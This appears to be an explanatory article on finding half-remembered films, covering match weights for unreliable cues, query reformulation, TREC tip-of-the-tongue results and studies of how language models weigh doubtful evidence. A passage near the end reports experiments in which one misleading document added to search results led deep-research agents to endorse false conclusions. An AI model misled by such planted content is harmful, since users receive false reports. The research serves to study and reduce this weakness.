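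The user's certainty raised the weight of a match by less than half a bit but lowered the weight of a mismatch by more than two and a half bits. The next table shows the same pattern over a wider range, with the same values of u.

| Chance that the user is right (m) | Actor agrees | Actor disagrees | Decade agrees | Decade disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a hard filter) | +8.97 | −∞ | +2.32 | −∞ |
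| 0.95 | +8.89 | −4.32 | +2.25 | −4.00 |
| 0.7 | +8.45 | −1.73 | +1.81 | −1.42 |
| 0.3 | +7.23 | −0.51 | +0.58 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | +5.64 | −0.15 | −1.00 | +0.17 |

A rare cue is useful even when the user is probably wrong about it. If the user has a 10% chance of being right about the actor, finding that actor in a film still adds 5.64 bits to the film's score, more than twice what the decade could add if the user were certain of it. Common cues add little, however sure the user is. If 60% of the films in a database are in English, "it was definitely in English" can add at most 0.74 bits. For rare cues, the amount a film gains by matching depends mostly on how rare the cue is, while the amount it loses by not matching depends on how reliable the user's memory of the cue is.

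A match on a rare detail should get most of its usual weight even if the user was unsure, and BM25 gives it full weight. This helps to explain why BM25 found fewer films when Arguello and colleagues deleted the hedged sentences from requests. They call retrieval systems "surprisingly robust" to expressions of uncertainty.

Film B's lead also depends on how rare the scene is. If the user remembered something that happens in one film in a hundred, such as a car going off a cliff, a matching scene would add only 6.49 bits, and film A would lead by about 1.3 to 1. An assistant should therefore look for the unusual part of a scene, such as a piano on the car's roof, which would make a match much stronger evidence.

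The example also assumes that film A is known to lack the scene. Often the assistant has only a plot summary that doesn't mention it. In Fellegi and Sunter's model, a field that is missing from a record has a weight of zero. A summary falls between a missing field and a full account, because it includes only some scenes. If a summary would mention this scene 40% of the time when the film has it, its absence from the summary lowers film A's score by only 0.64 bits instead of 3.32, and film B's lead shrinks from nearly 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. An assistant that treats a scene's absence from a summary as a contradiction will reject many correct films, especially when the user has described minor scenes.

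### Near misses

Most real cues are partly right. If a user says that a 1997 film came out in 1994, the film should still get some credit for being close. Fellegi and Sunter allowed for this by letting a comparison have more than two outcomes, such as two addresses that agree on the city but not on the street. Each outcome has its own m and u, and its weight is still log₂(m/u). For a year, invented numbers might look like this:

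| Candidate's release date | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year the user gave | 0.30 | 0.03 | +3.32 |
| 1 to 3 years out | 0.40 | 0.15 | +1.42 |
| 4 to 10 years out | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| More than 10 years out | 0.10 | 0.57 | −2.51 |

A film released three years from the year the user remembers gains more than one bit of evidence, and one released seven years away loses almost nothing. Filtering on the exact year would have removed the right film 70% of the time.

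The credit can be much larger when two actors look or sound alike. Someone who names Bill Pullman may be thinking of Bill Paxton. Suppose that the named actor is right 70% of the time, that a well-known double is right 15% of the time, and that only four films in a thousand feature such a double. A film with the double then gains 5.23 bits. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a film with neither actor loses 2.73 bits instead of the 1.73 it would lose if doubles got no credit. The assistant should decide who counts as a double before looking at the candidates. Otherwise it can find some resemblance between almost any two actors, and the credit becomes meaningless.

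### Hedges, popularity and failed searches

A hedge should lower m only moderately, because users also hedge out of politeness and no study gives a number for "I think" or "maybe" in a film request. For a rare cue, this barely affects the value of a match. If "maybe" means a 50% chance of being right, a film with the remembered actor still gains 7.97 bits, and a film without that actor loses only one. An assistant that ignores hedged cues therefore discards useful evidence.

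Match weights measure only how much the evidence changes the odds. The odds before any evidence, called the prior, depend partly on how many people have seen each film. If 20 times as many people have seen film A as film B, film A starts 4.32 bits ahead, and in the original example it would end up favoured by about 2.6 to 1. Fellegi and Sunter left priors out of their theorem because they were controlling two error rates separately, but they noted that minimising the overall chance of error would require them. An assistant also needs priors because it is trying to name the most probable film.

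Viewing figures are an imperfect prior. A user's friends would probably recognise a very famous film from the description, so a forum or an assistant may get fewer requests for it than its audience size would suggest. Popularity also affects u, because a star may appear in one film in 10,000 across a whole database but in a much larger share of the films people watch. If the prior is based on viewings, u should be too, or the assistant will overrate a match on a famous actor.

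The 8 to 1 figure compares only two films. In a collection of 500,000 films that were equally likely before the search, film B's 10.08 bits of evidence would still leave odds of about 460 to 1 against it, because other films might fit equally well.

Users also often rule things out. *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists exclusion criteria, along with uncertainty and false memories, among the features that make these requests hard for search systems. "I checked and it isn't X" is evidence against X, but the user may have checked badly. Suppose people who look at a poster reject the right film 30% of the time, people who rewatch the film reject it 2% of the time, and both groups reject a wrong film 98% of the time. A rejection based on the poster is then 1.71 bits of evidence against X, and one based on rewatching is 5.61 bits. An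 assistant should therefore find out how the user checked before dropping a film that otherwise fits well.

How much a rejection of X should count also depends on the user's reason for it. If they rejected X because the actor was wrong, the rejection repeats the actor cue, which has already lowered X's score, so lowering the score again would count the same evidence twice.

A failed search can also lower m. Suppose a user has a 70% chance of being right about the actor, but goes through the actor's films and doesn't find the one they want. If they would recognise the film 80% of the time on seeing it, the chance that the actor was in it falls to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3), or about 32%. A film without the actor then loses only about half a bit.

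### When cues go wrong together

Adding up match weights is correct only if the cues are independent, both for the right film and for the wrong ones, and cues about films often aren't.

Adding the weights of two details overstates the evidence if those details tend to occur together in the wrong films. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) gives the example of first and last names. Two different people who share a first name are more likely than usual to share a last name, because both names vary by ethnicity. Similarly, suppose a user remembers samurai and dialogue in Japanese, with a 90% chance of being right about each, and that 0.5% of films have samurai and 5% are in Japanese. Adding the two weights gives 11.66 bits. But if 90% of samurai films are in Japanese, knowing the language hardly narrows down the samurai films. The correct total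 is then 7.49 bits, so the sum overstates the likelihood ratio by a factor of 18.

A user's errors about a film can share a cause. Someone who has merged two films in memory may have taken the actor, his uniform and his accent from the wrong one. If each of these cues has a 30% chance of being false and the errors are independent, all three will be false only 2.7% of the time. If the errors always come from the same confusion, all three will be false 30% of the time. A model that assumes independence would then underestimate this probability by a factor of about 11 and penalise the right film three times for one mistake.

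Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence their weights lose their meaning as probabilities, but they believed the method would still usually link the right records if the files held enough identifying information. A film request may have only four or five useful cues, and two of them may come from the same wrong memory, so it offers much less protection against errors.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much additional agreeing reports from the same source are worth in an artificial case where each report is right 65% of the time. When the correlation between the reports' errors was 0.3, a second report was worth about half as much as an independent one, and a third was worth less than a fifth. At 0.6, the second was worth a quarter and the third almost nothing. An assistant can't use these figures directly, because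 nobody knows how correlated the errors are in a user's memories of, say, an actor and his uniform. But it can check whether one mistake would explain several mismatches and, if so, count them as roughly one mismatch against the candidate.

### Where the numbers would come from

An assistant can often estimate u by counting. A film database can give the share of films with a certain actor or from a certain decade, but not the share in which a man finds a sword in a cave. Estimating m is harder. Fellegi and Sunter could estimate it from the files by counting how often different fields agreed, but they warned that the estimates might be unstable unless the files were large. Doing the same for memory would require checking each cue in many solved requests against the correct film, and the estimate would still leave out unsolved requests.

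An earlier formal treatment in information retrieval used a single number for the whole memory. Azzopardi and de Rijke (2006), in *Automatic Construction of Known-Item Finding Test Beds*, wanted to test search engines without collecting real queries, so they simulated a person trying to find a document again. Their program picks a document and draws query words one at a time, with this chance of drawing the word t:

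(1 − λ) × p(t|d) + λ × p(t)

Here p(t|d) is the chance of drawing the word t from the document, and p(t) is the chance of drawing it from the whole collection. With probability λ, the simulated user has forgotten the document and produces a random word from the collection. At λ = 0 the memory is perfect, and at λ = 1 the user knows only that the document exists.

A search engine can use the formula in reverse and rank documents by how likely each one is to have produced the query. A word that doesn't occur in a document then multiplies its score by λ, relative to a random word. With λ = 0.3, the document loses 1.74 bits, almost exactly what film B lost for a wrong actor, because λ corresponds to 1 − m. With λ = 0, a single wrong word eliminates the document, so the query becomes a set of hard filters.

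Azzopardi and de Rijke set λ to zero in their experiment, so their simulated users never forgot anything. They generated 1,000 queries in each of three styles for a collection of about 170,000 emails. The right email ranked much higher for queries made of distinctive words than for real queries, and lower for queries made of frequent words. *Building simulated queries for known-item topics* (Azzopardi, de Rijke and Balog, 2007) extended the work to six European languages and improved how the program chose documents and words until its queries were comparable to real ones.

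The formula doesn't account for the errors described in the previous section. Its simulated user replaces a forgotten word with a random one, but a real user replaces a forgotten actor with a similar one, or a plain robe with whatever monks usually wear. The formula also gives every word the same λ, so it treats a name as no more likely to be wrong than the plot.

### What a language model can do instead

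A language model seldom has real values for m and u, and exact sums over invented numbers would give a false impression of precision. But it can still judge how rare a cue is and how likely the user is to be wrong about it, which are what the weights depend on. A rough scale is enough. For example, a match could add 8 points for a rare cue, 5 for an unusual one and 2 for a common one, and a mismatch could subtract 4 points if the user is sure, 2 if fairly sure and 1 if guessing.

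If the user is sure of the scene and fairly sure of the actor, film A gets 8 + 2 − 4 = 6 points on this scale and film B gets 8 + 2 − 2 = 8. If the user is sure of the actor too, both films get 6. The full calculation gave the same conclusions.

Without such a scale, some models weigh unreliable evidence much better than others. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayes' rule. Shao and colleagues gave four newer models six reports from two sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how far reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports from one source almost exactly the correct weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much. When the reports were perfect copies, it gave three of them the weight of 2.9 independent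 reports, although together they were worth only one.

Shao and colleagues also tried a common remedy, telling the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly when the reports were independent, and their answers got worse. Telling a model to always treat related cues as one could also make a film search worse, by discarding the second of two details that the user remembered separately.

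Those models were given every number they needed. A film request supplies none, so a model has to notice for itself that a source is unreliable and then take that into account in its answer. Some models do only the first. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting sources, one that had been right seven times out of eight and another only four times out of eight. Most of the models could nearly always identify the better source. The researchers also swapped the two track records, which would always change a Bayesian's answer if everything else were equal. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only about a third of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B never did.

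Prompting helped some of the models. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1 to about 26 percentage points, and an explicit rule for weighing evidence brought it to 64. Presenting the facts as a structured record instead of prose made almost no difference. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, none of the changes made the track records matter more, although the rule made the model more sensitive to whether reports came from independent evidence. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, up to GPT-5, and found that they hardly updated more for reliable news sources than for unreliable ones. They did better when first asked to rate the source's reliability. For a film search, both results suggest having the model write down how doubtful each cue is before it compares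 candidates.

Hedged wording can also lead a model to update in the wrong direction. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a sentence that should make some conclusion more or less likely, and introduced it either as something they had learned or with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, the models changed their estimates less with the second wording, by 2 to 9 percentage points. A smaller change is reasonable, though Jhang couldn't tell from the data how large it should have been. But in several configurations, the second wording also made models move their estimates in the wrong direction more often. The equivalent error for an assistant would be to treat "maybe it had Tom Hanks in it" as evidence against films with Tom Hanks, which makes sense only if the user is right less often than chance.

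It also matters when the assistant starts to doubt a detail. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B fully accepted a claim from an unreliable source and gave it up only after contrary evidence arrived, while the larger Qwen3-32B discounted it from the start. An assistant that behaves like the smaller model may build its first search around a name the user was unsure of, and never see the films that would have cast doubt on it.

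Models can also give too much weight to a contradiction. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal Bayesian would have after advice against its answer, and 1.1 times as much after advice that supported it. If the same holds in a film search, a casual "no, I don't think so" from the user could make the assistant abandon the right film.

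The order of the evidence affects how models weigh it, though it shouldn't. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models act as judges in a trial, and found that strong evidence followed by weak evidence led to far fewer convictions than Bayes' rule allows. Similarly, if a user describes a unique scene and then adds that the film was in colour, a model could become less confident in the right film, even though both details fit it.

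Having the model judge each cue separately and a program combine the judgments can avoid several of these problems. In LEAP, a system Jhang describes, the model estimates how likely each piece of evidence is, and a fixed formula combines the estimates with an explicit prior. The order of the cues then doesn't affect the total, and the program can keep a hedged match from counting against a film. But the formula will still count one confusion as three separate errors unless the model first groups the cues that might share a cause.

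## How to search when any detail may be wrong

An assistant can use match weights to compare candidates only after a search has found them, and the first search often misses the right one. In *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, Sotic and Kamps ran BM25 on the 622 requests in the 2025 TREC track and found the right page among the first hundred results for only 32% of them. An assistant therefore needs to search several times, each time allowing for a different possible mistake in the user's description.

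Arguello and colleagues reprint one of those requests in their overview of the track. The user had seen a clip on Facebook from a black-and-white "charlie chaplin sort of movie". Two people in "a horse or mule costume" run around while others try to catch them. The pair kick a few people, "probably guards", and get away on a bicycle, still in the costume.

The answer was *Another Fine Mess*, a Laurel and Hardy short from 1930. They do escape in an animal costume, but the animal is a wildebeest, the bicycle is a tandem and the men in uniform are police officers. The film also has sound, unlike most of Chaplin's comedies. These differences are small, but a search for a silent film with a horse costume would miss this one.

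### Splitting the request into cues

The assistant should first list the cues separately in the user's own words, keeping each hedge next to the words it qualifies. In this request, "probably" applies to the guards, not to the kicking. The user is unsure about the animal ("horse or mule") but seems sure that there was a costume with two people in it.

A hedge often applies to only one detail in a sentence. In a 2021 study, Arguello and colleagues quote a user who saw a film "somewhere around 1986-88" about a high-school boy who played electronic music on a keyboard. The user hedged only the year. BM25 matched the words "electronic music" to the right film's plot summary, so an assistant that treated the whole sentence as doubtful would have discounted its most useful part.

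Comparisons need the same care. Another user in that study said that a girl's dimple reminded them of Sarah Michelle Gellar. The comparison only describes the dimple, so searching Gellar's films would probably waste time. Similarly, "charlie chaplin sort of movie" describes a style and a period, and doesn't mean that Chaplin appears in the film.

The best-scoring team in the 2025 track had a language model turn every request into a list of cues, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025). The team also trained its own search and re-ranking models, so we can't tell from its score how much the list helped.

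### The queries for one request

The table shows the searches that an assistant could run for the Laurel and Hardy request, in order.

| Step | Query | Mistake it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the rarest and most reliable cues | two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle | None |
| Drop one cue | two people in a horse costume, chase, slapstick comedy | There was no bicycle |
| Drop a different cue | two men escape on a bicycle, slapstick comedy | There was no costume |
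| Replace a detail with a broader one | two people in an animal costume escape from police on a bicycle | The animal or the guards are wrong |
| Replace a name with lookalikes or a role | Laurel and Hardy, animal costume, bicycle (then Buster Keaton, then Harold Lloyd) | The user remembers the type of comedian and not the person |
| Widen the dates | slapstick comedy, horse costume, bicycle, 1910 to 1950, silent or sound | The film is later than Chaplin's name suggests |
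| Search groups of cues separately | comedy with a horse costume; separately, comedy with a bicycle escape | The user has merged two clips |

The first query leaves out "black and white" because the phrase fits thousands of films, and the guards because the user was unsure of them. It might fail, since a plot summary that uses the words "wildebeest" and "tandem" would share few words with the query. The query that names Laurel and Hardy has a much better chance. They made only about a hundred films together, so an assistant could read a summary of every one.

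Dropping one cue at a time works well when a request contains few errors. Suppose a request has six cues, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A query with all six has a 53% chance of being free of errors. Six more queries, each leaving out a different cue, raise the chance that at least one query is free of errors to 89%. Another 15 queries, each leaving out a different pair of cues, raise it to 98%.

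These extra queries matter most when the search tool uses hard filters or shows only the first few results. A false cue does less harm with BM25 alone, because it pushes other pages above the right one but doesn't remove it. If the assistant can't run all the queries, it should start by dropping the cue that would do the most harm if false, which is often a name or date used as a filter.

When the doubtful detail is a name, an assistant should search with a replacement and also without the name. One user in the 2021 study remembered Julia Stiles, but had looked through her films and recognised none of them. An assistant could try Erika Christensen, whom people often mistake for Stiles, and then search for the character without naming an actor. If the user remembers a character's name, the assistant can replace it with the character's role, such as "the detective's sister".

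The assistant should widen a date range before dropping it. Another user in the study wanted a film about a "super bus" and thought it was from the late 1970s. The best-known film that fits is *The Big Bus*, which came out in 1976, so a filter on 1977 to 1979 would remove it. If the user remembers when they saw the film, the range needs widening only toward earlier years. A film seen on television in about 2006 could have come out in any earlier decade but hardly much later than 2006.

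Searching for groups of cues separately helps when the user has merged two items, such as *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*. Dropping one cue isn't enough if three of the six come from the wrong film. Six cues can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, which is too many to be worth trying them all, so the assistant should divide them by scene or setting. Here, it would search for oil drillers in space and then for a wave that drowns New York. If each group strongly matches a different film, the assistant should keep both as candidates.

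### Pooling the results

The assistant now has several lists of results to combine. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives an item 1/(60 + rank) points for each list that contains it. This favours items that rank fairly well in several lists. An item ranked 60th in two lists gets 2/120, or 0.0167 points, which is slightly more than the 1/61, or 0.0164, for an item ranked first in one list and missing from the rest.

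Ranking films by their combined score across the result lists can miss the right one, because it may appear only in the one list whose query left out the false cue. It is safer to take the first 20 or so results from every list, whatever their combined score, and re-rank all of them.

In *Webis at TREC 2024*, Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini shorten each request in five different ways by leaving out words that would probably hurt the search. They then searched with the original request and the five short versions, and re-ranked the pooled results. Their best runs had the right page in the first thousand results for 82% of requests.

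The re-ranking worked far better with a shortened request. One re-ranking model scored 0.46 when it compared the pages with a short version and 0.07 when it used the original, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the right page near the top of the first ten. The model can take in only a few hundred words at a time, so a long request may have left little room for the page. Large language models don't have this limit and can re-rank against the full list of cues, including the user's hedges.

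The following year, Fröbe, Merker and colleagues repeated the shortening with two open models (*Webis at TREC 2025*). On the track's official measure, which also runs from 0 to 1, the run with OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0.369, the run with Llama scored 0.262, and plain BM25 scored 0.170. The gap between the two models suggests that choosing which words to leave out takes some judgement.

Pooling results from different kinds of search also helps. NIST's *Runs* (2025) describes a system that combined up to 20 titles suggested by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first 500 results from BM25 and the first 500 from a semantic search, which compares the meaning of texts instead of their words. The pool contained the right page for 66% of the requests, compared with 35% for Gemini's titles alone, 49% for the first thousand BM25 results and 55% for the first thousand semantic results.

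A semantic search can connect a horse costume with a wildebeest costume, but it may give too little weight to details the user remembered exactly. When Sotic and Kamps used semantic search to reorder the first hundred results from BM25, a keyword search, the number of test requests with the right page in the top ten rose from 113 to 125. On easier practice requests, which had more words in common with the right pages, the proportion with the right page in the top ten fell from 52% to 38%. An assistant that doesn't know which details are right needs both semantic and keyword search.

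### Whether to search on hedged details

The user was unsure about the guards, so an assistant might wonder whether to search on such details. The most direct evidence comes from a 2021 study by Arguello and colleagues, who indexed 69,132 film plots from Wikipedia and used each of 339 requests as a BM25 query. The right film came up in the top ten for 13.3% of the requests. The researchers then deleted every sentence of a given type from the requests and searched again.

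This table converts some of their percentages into numbers of requests. Each row covers only the requests that contained that type of sentence.

| Sentences deleted | Requests | In the top ten before | In the top ten after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 333 | 45 | 12 |
| Objects | 279 | 40 | 13 |
| Scenes | 304 | 42 | 19 |
| Anything with a hedge | 300 | 40 | 32 |
| Genre or tone | 118 | 9 | 9 |
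| Release date | 147 | 14 | 15 |
| Language | 81 | 9 | 11 |
| Visual style, such as colour or animation | 116 | 18 | 22 |
| When the user saw it | 196 | 26 | 29 |

Deleting the hedged sentences lowered the success rate from 13.3% to 10.7%, and the search found eight fewer films, so those sentences helped overall. The result doesn't show that they were as accurate or as useful as the other sentences. To show that, Arguello and colleagues would have had to delete an equal number of sentences without hedges and compare the drops in success rate.

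Sotic and Kamps deleted less. They removed only the expressions on a list of about 120, including "maybe", "kind of" and "definitely", so "maybe a red car" became "a red car". This could help because BM25 treats "maybe" as one more word to match. If a request is full of "definitely" and "maybe", BM25 could rank the page about the Oasis album *Definitely Maybe* too high.

Removing the hedge words made little or no difference. The official score rose from 0.170 to 0.176, and the right item appeared in the top ten for five more of the 622 requests. When the score covered only the first ten results, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Together with the 2021 result, this supports keeping uncertain details in the search, but it gives little guidance on what to do with the hedge words themselves.

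Removing hedge words raised the score by 25% on the set of practice requests where semantic reordering did badly. Sotic and Kamps attribute this to the language models that wrote those requests, and conclude that very frequent hedging comes from such models. They treat the test requests as human, but Arguello and colleagues report in their overview that language models also wrote 300 of the 622. This weakens their comparison. Sotic and Kamps also compiled the list of hedge words by reading practice requests, so the list may suit those better.

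They also tried to use what people ruled out. If a request said something like "not a sequel", their program took points away from pages that mentioned sequels near the top. The rankings didn't change, and the official score stayed at 0.170. The rule probably almost never applied, because it needed a word from a fixed list, such as "remake" or "animation", soon after the "not", and then the same detail near the start of a page. The result therefore doesn't show whether exclusions are useful. BM25 matches words without accounting for negation, so writing that the film isn't *Groundhog Day* makes that film's page rank higher. An assistant should leave exclusions out of the query and use them when it re-ranks the results.

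Search engines sometimes add words from the first few results to the query and search again, on the assumption that those results are roughly right. When Sotic and Kamps did this, the score for the top ten fell from 0.122 to 0.085, because the first results were usually the wrong items and the second search moved further towards them. An assistant could make the same mistake by adding details of a Chaplin film from the first results to its next query.

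### Details that the search engine can't match

In the 2021 experiment, searches worked slightly better when the requests left out sentences about language, visual style or release date. Arguello and colleagues attribute this to the index, which held only plot descriptions. These rarely say that a film is in English or in colour, so the words in those sentences had little to match in the right film's plot but could match other plots by chance. They add that such details may also be too general to help, since they fit so many films. The result doesn't show that people misremember these details, because Arguello and colleagues didn't check whether they were true.

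The differences are also small, at one request for release date, two for language and four for visual style. They justify keeping these details out of a search of plot summaries, but not distrusting them. If a film database has a field for the year or language, the assistant can use the detail there, with a wide range for the year. Otherwise it should save the detail for re-ranking. In the Laurel and Hardy request, "black and white" is true and would add almost nothing to a search of plots, but it could rule out a modern comedy with a similar scene.

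The viewing context is also more useful for judging results than for searching. Since the user saw only a clip, the costume may appear in just a minute or two of the film, so a plot summary could easily omit it.

### Having a language model rewrite the request

A language model can write the queries. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, February 2026) tested a simple version in which a small model, Mistral 7B, turns each request into one short keyword query. On the TREC test set, this raised the share of requests with the right page in BM25's first thousand results from 49% to 63%. After several rounds of re-ranking, the score for the top ten results was 0.371 with rewriting and 0.277 without it.

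The researchers also sorted 100 requests by type. Seven contained a false memory, and BM25 found the right page for three of them before rewriting and five after. For the five simplest requests, it found four before and three after. Such small changes mean little, because when the researchers ran the same rewriter three times on 100 requests, with settings that should have given identical results, the searches found 71, 70 and 75 of the right pages.

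Rewriting a query can make a doubtful detail look certain. The researchers told the model to delete phrases like "I think it was" and to remove uncertainty unless it was crucial. This does no harm in a BM25 search, which can't use the uncertainty, but they also used the rewritten query for re-ranking. If the model shortened "I think the actor was Tom Hanks" to "Tom Hanks", the re-ranker would get no sign of the user's doubt and could rank the right film lower for having a different actor.

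A rewrite can also add a detail the user never gave. The researchers told the model not to guess, and it mostly avoided guessing names. The published percentages suggest that the sample had 94 indirect references, such as a writer identified only by one of their books, and that the model replaced only one of them with a name. But the researchers also asked for specialist terms such as "anthology film", which can contain guesses too. A user who remembers several stories in one film may have seen an anthology, or a single plot that cuts between several characters.

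In *Decomposing Complex Queries for Tip-of-the-tongue Retrieval*, Lin, Lo and colleagues (2023) split requests for books into separate clues and sent each one to a suitable search tool, so a clue about a yellow cover went to a search of cover images. On a collection of 14,441 requests, this raised the share with the right book in the first five results by up to 7% in relative terms. The gain is modest, but language models have improved a great deal since.

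In their February 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues reported that clues worked significantly better when the model predicted what the book's record would say than when it copied the relevant words from the request. A reader's account of their experience often shares few words with a publisher's description, and a good guess can supply some of the missing words.

Training can further encourage guessing. According to NIST's run descriptions, a team from the Brazilian university UFMG trained a model to produce rewrites that moved the right item up the rankings. This rewards an invented detail whenever it helps. Such details may improve the search, but they would be a poor basis for telling the user why a film fits.

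An assistant can use guesses without mistaking them for the user's memories by keeping two records. The first is a list of cues, which contains only what the user said, in their words and with their hedges. The second is a set of queries, which can include any guess that might help find the item. The assistant searches with the queries but compares candidates only with the cues. If it guesses "Laurel and Hardy" and finds *Another Fine Mess*, the costume and the bicycle count as matches because the user mentioned them, but Laurel and Hardy don't.

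### When an agent follows a false clue

Many assistants now search as agents, reading the results of one search before deciding on the next, often for many steps. An agent can abandon a bad cue partway through, but it can also base every later search on an early mistake.

*DETOUR* (2026) tested agents on searches where some of the information was deliberately wrong. These errors were more common in searches that ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers think the models may have fixated on the false information. But every model also found the right answer in some searches that contained errors, so agents can recover from a false clue, though not reliably.

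False information that an agent finds while searching can be just as damaging. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested Gemini Deep Research and two other systems that search at length and then write a report. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusions in unaltered searches, but an average of 54.7% did after the researchers added one misleading document to the search results. Adding more misleading documents or changing the document's position in the results made little difference. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

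*DRNOISE* (2026) found a similar effect in tasks that strong agents could solve in clean conditions. Accuracy fell sharply when the agents came across a false but direct answer, even though they could have checked it against available records.

The false claims in those two experiments came from documents, and agents may treat a user's memory differently. They might trust it less than a published page, or they might trust it more because it is part of their task. Either way, a film search also involves plenty of misleading documents. If a user wrongly remembers that Julia Stiles was in the film, an agent can find hundreds of web pages about her films, and some of those films will partly match the other details.

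Agents can settle on a wrong answer even when every clue is true. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web searches on Korean topics, calls this "candidate capture". In one question, the agent must find a K-pop group that meets conditions on its members' nationalities, its albums and the competitions they entered before their debut. An agent may find a group that meets some of the conditions, gather evidence for that group and overlook the condition the group fails. Many of the failures in the test came after the agent had found the evidence it needed.

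When a candidate fails a condition, the agent should record the mismatch, lower the candidate's score accordingly and keep looking for something better. Rejecting every answer that fails a condition suits a test in which all the conditions are true, but in a search for a half-remembered film it would turn every cue into a hard filter. The agent would then reject *Another Fine Mess* because of the horse.

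The agent should also keep a log of which cues each search used. After several failures, it can look for a cue that all the searches shared, go back to the user's original message and start again without that cue. In the Laurel and Hardy search, the log might show that every query had included the word "horse".

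## How to check a candidate and decide whether to answer

Suppose a search without the word "horse" brings up *Another Fine Mess*. The assistant now has to work out whether the user saw this film or another old comedy with a costume in it. It can check each cue against a source, such as a plot summary, and mark the cue as confirmed, contradicted or not found. For each contradiction, it should ask whether people plausibly make that mistake.

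### Checking one cue at a time

| Cue | What a source shows | Mark | Plausible mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Black and white, from 1930 | Confirmed | |
| A "charlie chaplin sort of movie" | A slapstick comedy with Laurel and Hardy | Confirmed, since the user only compared the style | |
| Two people in a horse or mule costume | Two people in a wildebeest costume | Contradicted on the animal only | Yes. A two-person animal costume is usually a horse |
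| They kick a few people | Perhaps nothing, if the source is a short summary | Not found | |
| Those people are "probably guards" | Police officers | Contradicted | Yes. Both wear uniforms, and the user was unsure |
| They escape on a bicycle | They escape on a tandem | Confirmed | |

Both contradictions are easy to explain, so the film is still a very good fit. A film in which one man in a gorilla suit escapes by car would be a poor fit, because the user would have to be wrong about the number of people, the animal and the vehicle. An assistant can explain away almost any single mismatch, so it should also count how many separate explanations a candidate requires.

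A search system should check a candidate against every cue, even after the first few match. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 573 tip-of-the-tongue requests and found that some stopped at a partial match, as agents did in *K-BrowseComp*. One user wanted to identify a bank in Ibadan, Nigeria, and had only a photo of the building opposite. The user was sure only that the bank stood across the road from that building. ChatGPT-4o named a First Bank branch on Ring Road. In under 16 minutes, a person given the same request traced the photo to the Challenge Bus Terminal, found it on a map, and used street-level images to see that the bank across the road was a Zenith Bank.

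### When a source leaves a detail out

One request in the 2025 TREC track described an actor who was one of two men on a talk show with several women, and who appeared in commercials "for casinos maybe". The user was "pretty sure" it wasn't the show with Whoopi Goldberg. The answer was Jerry O'Connell. An assistant can easily confirm the talk show, because O'Connell and another man co-hosted *The Talk* with three women, and Goldberg is on *The View*. But biographies seldom list commercials, so their absence is very weak evidence against him.

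The same applies to scenes, since a plot summary omits most of them. For *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had to collect scripts or subtitles for 998 of 1,000 popular films to find that about 12% mention Hitler. Plot summaries would have missed most of the passing references. An assistant should therefore mark a scene as contradicted only if the source describes something incompatible or is detailed enough that it would include the scene. If a scene matters, subtitles, reviews and episode guides are worth searching, as are content guides for parents, which often list individual scenes.

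Failing to find a title is much stronger evidence that the user misremembered it than failing to find a scene, because almost any released film has its title recorded somewhere. Jung and Gonen (2026) used similar reasoning in *PhantomBench*, where they made up more than 60,000 names and technical terms by recombining parts of real ones. They treated a name as non-existent if it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they checked a sample with a web search, it flagged only 4.6% as existing. So if an assistant can't find a title in any film database or on the web, it should assume the title is wrong, though a home video or a student film could be an exception.

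### Invented titles and invented scenes

A language model may also invent a title, or name a real film and invent scenes that fit every cue.

Whether a model invents something depends partly on how the question is worded. Jung and Gonen asked models about made-up festivals, conferences, accidents and creative works. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated these as real 9% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 31% of the time when asked what the name referred to, a question that implies the thing exists. Models that often declined to answer about invented names also tended to decline about rare real ones (a correlation of 0.78 across models and question types). This suggests that models have trouble telling an obscure film from one that doesn't exist, so an assistant should look up every title it proposes.

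Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026), in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, included this step in their system, which pooled titles from Gemini 2.5 Flash with other search results. A program looked for each title among the Wikipedia articles in the collection. It tried the exact title first, then redirects and alternative names, and finally the title without any part in brackets, such as "(1996 film)". It dropped any title that still had no match. The final step can find the right work even if the year is wrong, but it could also match a different work with the same name. A match shows only that the title exists, so the assistant still has to check the cues.

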